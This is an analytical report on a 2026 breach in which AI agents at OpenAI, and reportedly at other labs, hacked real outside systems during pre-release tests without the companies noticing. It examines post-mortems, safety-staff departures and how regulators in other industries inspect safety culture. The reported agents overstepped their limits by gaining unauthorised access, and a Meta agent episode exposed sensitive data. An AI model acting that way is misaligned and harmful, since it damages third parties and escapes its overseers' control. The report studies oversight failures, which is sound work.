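In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reports. 杨 also names Google and reports that the models acted without the companies' knowledge. By that account, several leading labs shared an organisational weakness, because their agents could attack outsiders before anyone at the company noticed.

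This makes it harder to blame the breach on anything peculiar to OpenAI. If labs with different leaders, structures and reporting habits all had such incidents, shared causes, such as more capable models and the way labs test them, probably explain a good deal. The news accounts of the other labs' disclosures don't cover whether early observations there also failed to reach the right people, so they can't be used to compare a lab where warnings got through with one where they did not.

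According to 杨, OpenAI had the largest number of worrying incidents, more than ten. Its agents may have been less safe or its controls weaker, but it may also have searched harder, since it reviewed millions of records after the breach. Edmondson's more open hospital units similarly recorded more errors. Anthropic's announcement came shortly after OpenAI's, perhaps because OpenAI's admission prompted others to check their own records or made such admissions less damaging. In either case, the dates on which labs disclose incidents are weak evidence of when the incidents became more common.

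Meta had also had an internal incident earlier in the year. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes it from other outlets' reporting. An engineer used an in-house agent to help with a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum, and the episode ended with sensitive data exposed to employees who were not authorised to see it. The reporting drew on company communications and an incident report, so Meta had evidently written an account of what went wrong, but outsiders learned about it from journalists. There may be many internal reports of this kind, and those that leak are unlikely to be typical.

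### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to investigate the breach: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three investigators found after six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 unredacted records of what agents did. The report is valuable for understanding the agents, but it can't establish who at OpenAI knew what.

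OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May observation. The June alert and the July outage fell within this period, but virtually all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, all about the models, the test or the agents' conduct. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope.

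OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about their conclusions, but these did not concern the organisation. They had not seen OpenAI's own report before it was published, and checking its claims was not part of their task. The involvement of two independent organisations is therefore not evidence for OpenAI's account of May, June or 5 July.

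OpenAI says that other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped to validate its key findings. But OpenAI had hired them to assist its lawyers, and they have not published a separate account of who knew what. In the Uber case, by contrast, the transport safety board decided for itself what to investigate, and concluded that the company's management had contributed to a death. Nobody with comparable independence has yet reported on how OpenAI's management handled the warnings.

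### What company post-mortems leave out

Company post-mortems can still be good evidence, particularly when a company admits something it could have concealed. OpenAI had no obvious need to reveal that on-call staff let a test continue after an alert, and the admission is more credible because it is embarrassing. The dates are also probably accurate, since most come from computer logs and other people may be able to check them.

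The first version of an incident report is often incomplete, though. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention the signs in May and June, either then or in its updates of 28 and 29 July. OpenAI called the findings preliminary and may not have known about all the signs yet. Anyone who studied the case in July would have classed it as a failure without warning, just as anyone who relied on Microsoft's first explanation would have recorded the wrong cause. Researchers who search post-mortems for warning signs should use the latest version and expect that some cases with no reported signs did have them.

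Legal risk also affects the wording. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in its post published the same day, it wrote that they "should" have. Only "should" implies that somebody made a mistake. Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena that week, and other states had told it to preserve documents. A company in that position has good reasons to describe its systems' behavior in detail but its managers' decisions only in general terms.

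A thorough technical post-mortem can also reveal little about communication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compares OpenAI's report with the one Hugging Face published in July. She finds OpenAI's less technical, with no code excerpts, and notes that it omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Those details would help engineers prevent a repeat, but they wouldn't show who read the June alert or what that person thought it meant. The same is true of the agents' own records, which Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish.

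The law may not require a company to report such an incident. The Next Web points out that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applies to models placed on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part, so it isn't entirely clear whether the duty applies. If labs can choose which internal incidents to publish, the published ones will be a poor guide to the rest.

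Software companies often sensibly leave individuals' names out of "blameless" post-mortems, because people tell investigators more when they don't expect punishment. A company can do this and still say which team had the information, whom it told, and who had the authority to stop the work. OpenAI said in August that it was separately reviewing its processes for responding to alignment incidents and had not yet finished.

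OpenAI's report also contains no information about ordinary weeks. It describes one alert in June after which staff let a test continue, but omits how many other alerts they received that month and how many tests they stopped. Letting the test continue looks careless if this was one of three serious alerts, but most people in their place would probably have done the same if it was one of 300 and the others had led to nothing.

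## Departures, reorganisations and uninformed boards at AI labs

OpenAI's account of the July 2026 breach spans only a few weeks, but the public record goes back to 2022 and covers who left the company, which safety teams it closed and what its directors did not know. That is long enough to check whether these signs came before the breach and whether other labs had them too. Much of the record consists of resignation posts, short company statements and newspaper reports with anonymous sources. The testimony of former directors, which a jury heard in spring 2026, is better evidence, although none of the witnesses was neutral.

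### What OpenAI's directors did not know

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, then a director, testified that the board learned of the launch from social media and that she was used to this sort of thing, according to Daily Journal. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* quotes another director, Shivon Zilis, as saying the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". A third, Tasha McCauley, said she had thought OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but that it needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, Piedmont Exedra reports. Directors also worried that Altman had not disclosed potential conflicts of interest, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit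 is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

All three testified in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Toner and McCauley had voted to remove Altman, while Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Although they had different reasons to dislike what happened, they agree about ChatGPT. Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, reported in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), may be true but has no bearing on what the directors knew.

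OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and its executives may have thought it too minor to mention to the board. Similarly, NASA's outside safety regulators heard about a fault only if engineers had already classed it as serious. A board that lets managers decide what is important enough to report has no way to notice when they misjudge it.

In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned five days later under pressure from employees and investors, and Fortune (2025) reports that questions about the episode persisted for months. The directors explained so little that the dismissal was itself an opaque personnel change. OpenAI later announced that a law firm's review had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. If so, the dispute is good evidence of a communication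 breakdown at the top of the company but weak evidence about any particular hazard. It does show that a board can't use its power to stop a launch if nobody tells it about the launch.

### The exits of 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and the company closed the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Sutskever made no such accusation and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Only Leike's departure was a public protest, although people often cite the two together as one.

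Leike also gave his reasons for leaving. His departure therefore resembles an external allegation more than an unexplained resignation, and readers can check parts of his account. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, cites a report in *Fortune* that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and that about 16 remained. He could count his former colleagues, but he was inferring their motives when he said that people were "sort of individually giving up".

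In October Miles Brundage resigned after more than six years at OpenAI. He had led the AGI Readiness team, which *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes as thinking about policies to help the company and society. OpenAI divided the team among other departments. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a separate question. He complained more specifically about limits on what he could publish.

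Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher who left the following year, made a similar complaint. He told colleagues that his team was "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as raise problems, because it puts the technology into the world. Two people in different teams therefore objected to the same thing about a year apart. Their complaints are more useful to an investigator than two more resignations would be, because the investigator could look up which papers the company had held back.

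### The terms of leaving

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit papers forbade criticism of the company and could put a departing employee's equity at risk. Silence from employees who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they were content. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of the article, Altman admitted that the papers were a problem and promised to revise them. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the clauses.

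This makes it hard to compare the number of public complaints over time. Suppose ten safety researchers leave a lab each year and five of them object to how it handles hazards. If one in five objectors speaks out while the clause is in force and four in five afterwards, public complaints rise from one a year to four, even though neither the lab's safety nor the number of objectors has changed.

Even people who were free to talk often stayed vague. After current and former AI lab staff published an open letter in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that signatories of such letters fail to connect their "high-level hand-wringing" to specifics. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, though confidentiality agreements may partly explain the lack of detail.

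### Who assesses the worst risks

The personnel changes that best fit the definition of opaque were in OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work without announcing it publicly. Obsolete reports that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had been out of the job for three weeks when outsiders learned of it from his LinkedIn page in April 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Candela was focusing on areas that excited him and that a Safety Advisory Group now handled all safety governance. The spokesperson added that the group's leadership would rotate every year to balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

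That is a respectable reason, and the navy crews the Berkeley researchers admired rotated too. But OpenAI gave it only after a journalist asked, and its updated safety framework did not name the group's members. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" even for staff: "I could never really tell what we had promised". This is the clearest description of an information silo in any lab's public record, but it comes from one anonymous person.

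The Preparedness team changed again at the end of July 2026, weeks after the breach. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had closed it, which OpenAI denied. Another outlet repeated the report without first asking OpenAI. That outlet's later article, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), reports that both sides agree senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, whose role in this it had not previously made public.

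The argument is partly about whether "disbanded" is the right word. Constantin first wrote that no single team had an overall view any more. If all the leads report to one person, she may have one, provided they tell her what she needs to know. An inspector could test this by asking the biology lead what the cyber lead's team found last month.

OpenAI had also closed its Mission Alignment team early in 2026. It had set up the team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, had become "chief futurist". A spokesperson called it a routine reorganisation. The team did not test models or approve releases, so it is hard to say what safeguard OpenAI lost by closing it, although the team's name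 makes the closure sound alarming.

A team's work can continue after the team is closed. Zico Kolter, the director who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in 2026 that about 200 people at the company worked on safety and that other teams had taken on some of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams' research, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). This is consistent with Kokotajlo's figure, because his 30 people studied the control of future systems, while Kolter's 200 include those who write rules for today's products. Neither number shows whether the people who remained had any influence over releases.

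### February 2026 and after the breach

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a letter that referred to poets and global crises. NDTV reports that commentators suggested the company had compromised on safety. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) concludes that the letter expresses sorrow but makes no accusation. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its models in the same week, and readers treated the two events as one story.

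People also left OpenAI that week, and *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) grouped them with Sharma as safety researchers walking out, though their reasons had little in common. Zoë Hitzig left over OpenAI's plans for advertising. Tech Brew (2026) remarked that another employee's exit "just happens to come right after" she opposed an adult mode for ChatGPT, but OpenAI said her exit was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The anonymous blog Intelligibberish reported that nearly half the founding team of xAI, Musk's AI company, had left by then, but the blog is weak evidence and founders are not safety staff.

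More people spoke out after the breach. In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important staff still working there publicly endorsed the view that labs may be racing towards catastrophe.

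By Westrum's standards this counts in Anthropic's favour, because people there evidently expected to keep their jobs after publicly agreeing with a critic. But leaders can hear a warning and carry on anyway, as they did at Texas City. At an AI lab, they might do so because they fear that rivals would overtake them.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's main launches, resigned in October and called the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. The company replied that it was tightening the security of its test systems and improving its monitoring. In the same week, it shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's safety tests. A company with a sound culture would do the same, but one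 cancelled launch doesn't refute Robinson's criticism.

Two days before Robinson's exit became public, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, as CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported. They had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. The company has not disclosed what the information was or who received it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge the stated reason, since sharing an unreleased model's design and sharing a warning about it would both break the same policy.

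### Did the exits give warning?

Coxon, Robinson and the three researchers left after the breach, so their exits could not have been warning signs and may partly have resulted from it. The other exits and closures at OpenAI came before the breach. Superalignment closed 26 months earlier and AGI Readiness 21 months earlier, and the news about Mission Alignment came out five months earlier.

This test was easy to pass, though, because OpenAI rarely went long without closing a safety team or losing or reassigning a well-known safety leader. It closed the Superalignment team in May 2024 and reassigned Mądry in July. The alignment lead John Schulman left in August, Brundage in October and the safety lead Lilian Weng in November. Candela moved the next April, and OpenAI closed the Mission Alignment team in February 2026. An observer who went on alert for six months after each of these events would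 have been on alert for about 22 of the 26 months before the breach. A breach at a random moment in those 26 months would have had about an 85% chance of falling during an alert, so its actual timing is almost no evidence that these events predicted it.

The next test is whether labs with fewer public departures avoided similar incidents, in which a lab's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing.

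| Lab | Public safety exits and closures before July 2026 | Similar incident disclosed in summer 2026? | Time from exit to incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Many, from 2023 on | Yes | 5 to 26 months after team closures |
| Anthropic | Few, with Sharma's the best known | Yes | Under 6 months from Sharma's exit to disclosure |
| Meta | Few | Yes | No clear starting point |
| Google | Few | Yes, by one news account | No clear starting point |
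| xAI | Many founders, but few known safety staff | Not among the labs named | No incident to date |

Anthropic and Meta had fewer public departures but still had incidents. Anthropic's incidents happened some time before it disclosed them, so they may have occurred sooner after Sharma's resignation than it appears, or even before it. xAI had many departures, if its founders are counted, and no reported incident, but it may have missed incidents it did not look for.

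Five labs would have been too few to settle the question anyway. Suppose two of them had many exits and only those two had incidents. There are ten ways to pick two labs from five, so chance alone would produce that match one time in ten, which falls short of the usual standard of one in twenty. The labs are also not independent, because they use similar methods and compete for the same researchers, several of whom, like Coxon, have worked at more than one.

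It is also unclear whether knowing about the departures would have helped an observer predict incidents. In June 2026, someone who had never heard of Leike or Sharma could have named most of the labs that soon had incidents by listing the companies with the most capable agents. The statements people wrote when they left may be more useful than the number of departures. In 2024 Leike called for more work on security and monitoring, both of which turned out to be weak in 2026. His complaint about products also matches the reply that executives gave to the two employees who later warned them about monitoring. But security and monitoring were only two of the eight items he listed. The two employees' private e-mails were far more specific, but outsiders could not read them until after the breach.

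### Other reasons to leave, and to keep quiet

People leave fast-growing companies all the time, and growth can make an ordinary departure look like a sign of trouble. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that three and a half years had made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Growth can make such long service rare even without mass resignations. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, only about 9% of employees will have been there for at least three and a half years (1 ÷ 2^3.5). Growth also increases the number of departures. If a tenth of safety staff leave each year, a group of 30 loses three people and a group of 200 loses 20, which is enough for a news story every few weeks.

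Rivals also recruit these people. Schulman went to Anthropic and then to a company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Weng also joined Murati's company. People may make such moves because they think the new employer is safer or because it pays better. Either way, OpenAI loses their knowledge, but the industry as a whole may keep it.

Share sales affect when employees leave. An employee who has just sold shares can afford to resign, while one who expects a stock-market listing has a reason to stay and avoid trouble. Huamani notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list in September 2026. A burst of exits after a sale might reflect unhappiness that had built up over years, or the first chance to leave with money.

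Comparing how often safety staff and other employees leave is one way to separate these explanations from a safety problem. OpenAI lost its head of systems safety and its ethics chief in mid-2026, but CTech's list of departures also includes a former chief operating officer and an executive who had spent eight months building up sales to corporate customers. If salespeople and safety researchers leave at the same rate, they probably leave for a shared reason. Kokotajlo's figures suggest that nearly half of one safety group left within months, which is high by most standards, but nobody has published the rate for the rest of the company over the same period.

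Some people leave because they disagree with a company's strategy, not because they think it handles hazards badly. Hitzig objected to advertising, and the head of OpenAI's robotics work resigned in 2026 over the company's dealings with the Pentagon, as Gizmodo reported. Someone who opposes a company's military work may still think it tests its models carefully.

Press attention is also uneven. OpenAI makes the best-known chatbot, had a public fight over its chief executive and then went through a trial in which its former directors testified. A researcher who leaves Meta or Google over the same worry as one who leaves OpenAI may get only a paragraph of coverage. Coverage also depends on timing. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public interest after Coxon's post, which was bound to bring the next resignation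 more coverage than it would have had a month earlier.

A lab with few public exits may have contented staff, or staff who would lose money by speaking out. OpenAI's exit papers could for years have made an unhappy workforce look loyal. A lab's exit contracts can help to tell which is the case. If few departing staff criticise the lab, that is mild evidence in its favour when they are free to do so, but no evidence when they would lose their shares. Few exits also don't show that a lab is open. Google had no comparable run of resignations, but in April 2025 it had still not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model then available.

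## How regulators in other industries inspect these signals

Outsiders have had to judge AI labs largely from resignation posts, leaks and court testimony. In some older industries, a regulator can interview staff and ask who took over a departed manager's duties. This section compares four of these regulatory systems.

| Industry | What the regulator examines | Who sees the results | What the public sees | What can follow a bad result |
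|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Causes of faults, staff allegations, interviews | Plant owner and regulator | Inspection reports, warning letters, counts of allegations | Extra inspections, orders, fines, a delayed restart |
| US aircraft manufacturing | Production audits, reports of pressure on inspectors, one expert panel | Company and regulator | The panel's report, but not the company's documents | Loss of authority to certify aircraft, a cap on production, fines |
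| Dutch banking | How directors behave and make decisions | The bank's board and its supervisor | General lessons, usually without names | A plan agreed with the board, or formal measures |
| British chemicals | The company's own assessment of a planned reorganisation | The company, and inspectors who ask for it | Enforcement notices and basic facts about the site | An order to improve or stop, or prosecution |

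### Nuclear power: from a fault to a warning letter

Inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) start with a fault, such as a pump that staff failed to repair. They rate how much it matters for safety and tag it with the cause that best explains it. An NRC list from the 2000s groups the causes under headings such as decision-making, resources and the programme for fixing known problems. Under decision-making, managers should go ahead with an action only if it has been proved safe, even if nobody has proved it unsafe. The NRC has since reworded the list but still tags faults in the same way.

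The NRC doesn't read much into one tagged fault, but if several in a year share a tag, it treats them as a theme and expects the plant's owner to deal with it. If the theme persists, the agency can ask for an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture. This ties culture to things an inspector can check, but something has to go wrong before there is a fault to tag, so the tags are at best leading indicators of larger failures.

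The NRC also relies on what staff tell it. It expects every plant to have a *safety conscious work environment*, in which employees feel free to raise concerns with managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. A plant that offers an alternative channel for concerns must keep it independent of line management. Managers should also consider whether disciplinary action will discourage other employees from raising concerns. Inspectors ask about these conditions in interviews, and employees can take an allegation directly to the NRC.

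If staff appear afraid to raise concerns, the NRC sends the nuclear plant's owner a letter warning of a "chilled work environment". *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017), published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes several cases. The San Onofre plant in California received a letter in March 2010, after a sharp rise in allegations. Nearly a quarter of the workers the NRC interviewed believed that managers would retaliate against anyone who took concerns to the agency. The owner drew up a 33-step plan and met the NRC twice that year to discuss it. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, control-room operators alleged that managers were putting the schedule ahead of safety. The NRC sent a letter in March 2016, and the owner replied in April that it had changed some senior managers and improved communication.

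In 2004, the owner of the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey set up an executive board to review proposed disciplinary actions, promotions and transfers and make sure that none was a punishment for raising a concern. Someone other than the employee's boss would therefore check the reason for each change, though outsiders might still not learn it.

Lochbaum calls the NRC's interventions "both successful and sustainable" because later problems at several of the plants came from causes such as poor maintenance and deficient procedures, not from poor safety culture. His praise is somewhat more credible because he is a critic of the agency, although it also supported his argument that the NRC should apply the same remedies to itself. But poor maintenance can result from poor culture. The NRC also tends to step in when a plant looks at its worst, so some plants would probably have improved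 anyway.

### Davis-Besse: staff who spoke and managers who did nothing

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking cooling water had corroded away nearly six inches of metal in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving about a quarter of an inch. If that had given way, the rapid loss of cooling water could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection of the lid because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor.

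The NRC had considered Davis-Besse one of the safest plants in the country and moved inspection effort elsewhere. In 2001 it asked the owners of similar reactors to check for cracks in the same part of the vessel by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse delay the check and keep running until February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced that decision.

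Workers at Davis-Besse did report problems, but managers left them uncorrected for long periods. The NRC contrasted the plant with Millstone in Connecticut, where workers had kept quiet because they feared retaliation. Millstone's three reactors shut down in 1996 with a long list of unresolved safety problems. Fear was not the main problem at Davis-Besse, where only 7% of workers said in 2003 that they could not raise concerns without fear, though the figure might have been higher before the discovery. An inspector looking for frightened staff would have been more worried about San Onofre. Counting old problems that nobody had fixed would have been more useful at Davis-Besse, as at Texas City.

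The NRC fined the owner $5.45 million, a record at the time. The reactor stayed shut for two years, and the NRC allowed it to restart on condition that an outside firm assessed the plant's safety culture every year for at least five years. In 2006 the agency also revised its inspection programme for all plants to cover safety culture more fully, including through the tags. The revised programme might have helped at Davis-Besse, but only if inspectors had been looking, because a plant with a good reputation and few inspections will collect few tags.

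### Boeing: what the documents did not show

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 Congress ordered an expert review of safety culture at companies that make large passenger aircraft and certify some of their own work, which in practice meant Boeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets more than 1,000 Boeing employees carry out inspections and approvals on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but they must do this work independently, so pressure on them is itself a safety problem.

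The panel, which included specialists from NASA, worked from March 2023 to February 2024. According to its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees from the production line to the boardroom.

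By comparing these sources, the panel found that Boeing's written safety procedures followed international standards, but many employees did not know what the procedures were for or their own role in them. The panel called this a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company. Boeing had launched an online reporting system called Speak Up in 2019, but staff doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to raise concerns with their manager. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those concerns.

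Some employees hesitated to report anything because the manager who investigated a report could also decide their pay and promotion. Boeing had reorganised the employees who work on the FAA's behalf to shield them from such pressure. The panel thought the new structure was better but still allowed retaliation, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. Some of these employees reported changes in their leaders' behaviour or new assignments they had not asked for. The panel requested data on whether Boeing's protective measures were working, but the company supplied none.

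An earlier inspection had found much less. The FAA audited Boeing's safety management system in June 2021 and reported "zero unsatisfactory components", according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). The system was six months old, so the audit may have been fair at the time, but the FAA did not formally review the system again.

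The panel published its report in February 2024, seven weeks after a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. This can't be counted as a successful prediction, because the panel did not study another manufacturer and employees of a safer company might have made similar complaints.

The FAA reacted to the accident faster than it had to the complaints. It temporarily limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month (WBHM, *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*). By September 2024 it had agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing alone (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). In June 2025 the NTSB concluded that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the two years before the accident (*Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance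 and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*). It also recommended that another independent panel review Boeing's safety culture (*In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*).

In July 2026 Boeing regained full authority to issue the certificates that declare each new 737 MAX and 787 safe to fly. It had lost this authority for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA had issued certificates in alternating weeks, and the FAA (2026) reports that over eight months, findings on production quality were comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own. This is a better test than most in this field because it compares the same factories under both arrangements. If pressure from managers had made Boeing's inspectors much more lenient, the findings might have differed. But everyone knew about the comparison, and it did not measure whether staff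 felt free to speak.

The FAA says it will continue to assess Boeing's safety culture, but outsiders may not hear much about the results. *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, September 2026) reports that Boeing paid a penalty for 737 production and safety violations without any public announcement.

### Dutch banks: observers in the boardroom

Since 2011, De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, has examined how the directors of financial firms behave as well as how much capital the firms hold. It began examining behaviour after the 2008 financial crisis, in which boards had approved disastrous decisions with little argument. The central bank hired organisational psychologists to work alongside its ordinary supervisors, and its 2015 book, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, describes their methods.

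A review usually examines a specific topic, such as how a board makes large decisions. The team reads minutes and other papers, may send a questionnaire, and interviews directors and the people who work with them. It then sits in on a board meeting and notes who speaks, who interrupts, whether anyone questions the chief executive, and what happens to a person who does.

Suppose the minutes of a bank's last ten board meetings record no disagreement. The directors may agree, or they may have given up arguing. The second explanation is more likely if the risk director tells an interviewer that she has serious doubts about a takeover, then says nothing when the board discusses it in front of the observers. Regulators could not have learned this from the minutes alone, and probably not from a staff survey either.

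The team tells the board what it saw and asks for the directors' reaction. The board usually then agrees to make changes, and the supervisor checks on them later. The supervisor can take formal measures in serious cases, but a finding that the chief executive talks too much, for example, is hard to turn into a breach of the law. Directors may also behave better while a supervisor is watching. A team that has already interviewed them can partly account for this by comparing what they do in the meeting with what they and their colleagues said beforehand.

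There is little public evidence that the reviews prevent failures. In 2018 ING, the largest Dutch bank, agreed to pay €775 million because it had failed for years to stop customers laundering money. Prosecutors said it had put business ahead of compliance. Most of the violations happened while the central bank was running its culture reviews. The results of those reviews are confidential, which probably makes directors more candid, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers missed the problem, warned the bank about it or never looked at that part of the business.

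### Chemical plants: assessing a reorganisation before it happens

British regulators expect chemical companies to consider, before cutting jobs, that the cuts can remove people who would have passed on difficult safety information. In November 2026 Boeing's commercial aircraft division said it would cut 5% of its workforce. The next day the company's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, told a conference that such information usually surfaces first on the factory floor, according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026). He warned that managers who relied solely on dashboards and reports might become disconnected.

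Under British law, sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances must have a system for managing change. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates them, expects the system to cover reorganisations and staff cuts as well as new equipment. It advises companies to assess the risks of the new arrangement separately from the risks of the transition, when people are learning new jobs while still doing parts of their old ones.

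The company first lists the safety tasks that each affected person does, including informal ones, and names who will do them after the change. Before anyone loses a job, it tests the new arrangement on paper against possible emergencies. Suppose operators have 20 minutes between the first alarm and a dangerous pressure, and closing a valve by hand takes 12. With three people on the night shift, one can stay at the controls while another goes straight to the valve. With two, the only person free to go may be 15 minutes away at the other end of the site, so the valve would close after 27 minutes, seven minutes too late.

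This is the closest any of the four systems comes to inspecting opaque personnel changes. The company must work out what the departing person did for safety and who will do it next, but it doesn't have to reveal why the person left. The assessment also doesn't depend on whether departures predict accidents, because it concerns a particular job and a particular hazard.

However, the company does the assessment itself, and managers who have already promised savings to investors have a reason to conclude that the cuts are safe. Inspectors may not look at the assessment until a later visit. If a company gradually leaves vacancies unfilled and never announces a reorganisation, it may never assess the losses.

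The evidence for the requirement comes mainly from accidents. Five people died in a fire at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Yorkshire in 1992, after a reorganisation had left some managers overloaded. Esso had moved its engineers away from the Longford gas plant several years before the 1998 explosion there. After the Texas City refinery explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that American rules require similar reviews of mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts. These cases make the risk plausible, but they don't show how many accidents the British assessments have prevented.

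### Coached answers, misleading scores and slow regulators

Companies can prepare their staff for an inspection. Some Boeing employees told the expert panel that the company's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. The briefing may only have explained their rights, but some panel members felt that employees treated the interviews as an audit rather than a chance to talk openly. All the panel's requests to Boeing went through two company contacts, and non-disclosure agreements kept proprietary information out of the report. If these arrangements biased the findings, they probably made Boeing look better than it was, so the panel's criticisms are more credible.

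Survey respondents are harder to coach in person, but managers and regulators can easily read too much into the scores. Carroll, in *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process*, describes a 1996 survey of 130 engineers at a US nuclear plant, which a vice president ordered after noticing that some were reluctant to speak in department meetings. Of the 115 who replied, 85% agreed that too many people at the plant worried about being blamed for mistakes. Carroll points out that this could mean a culture of blame, a habit of worrying, or too many mistakes.

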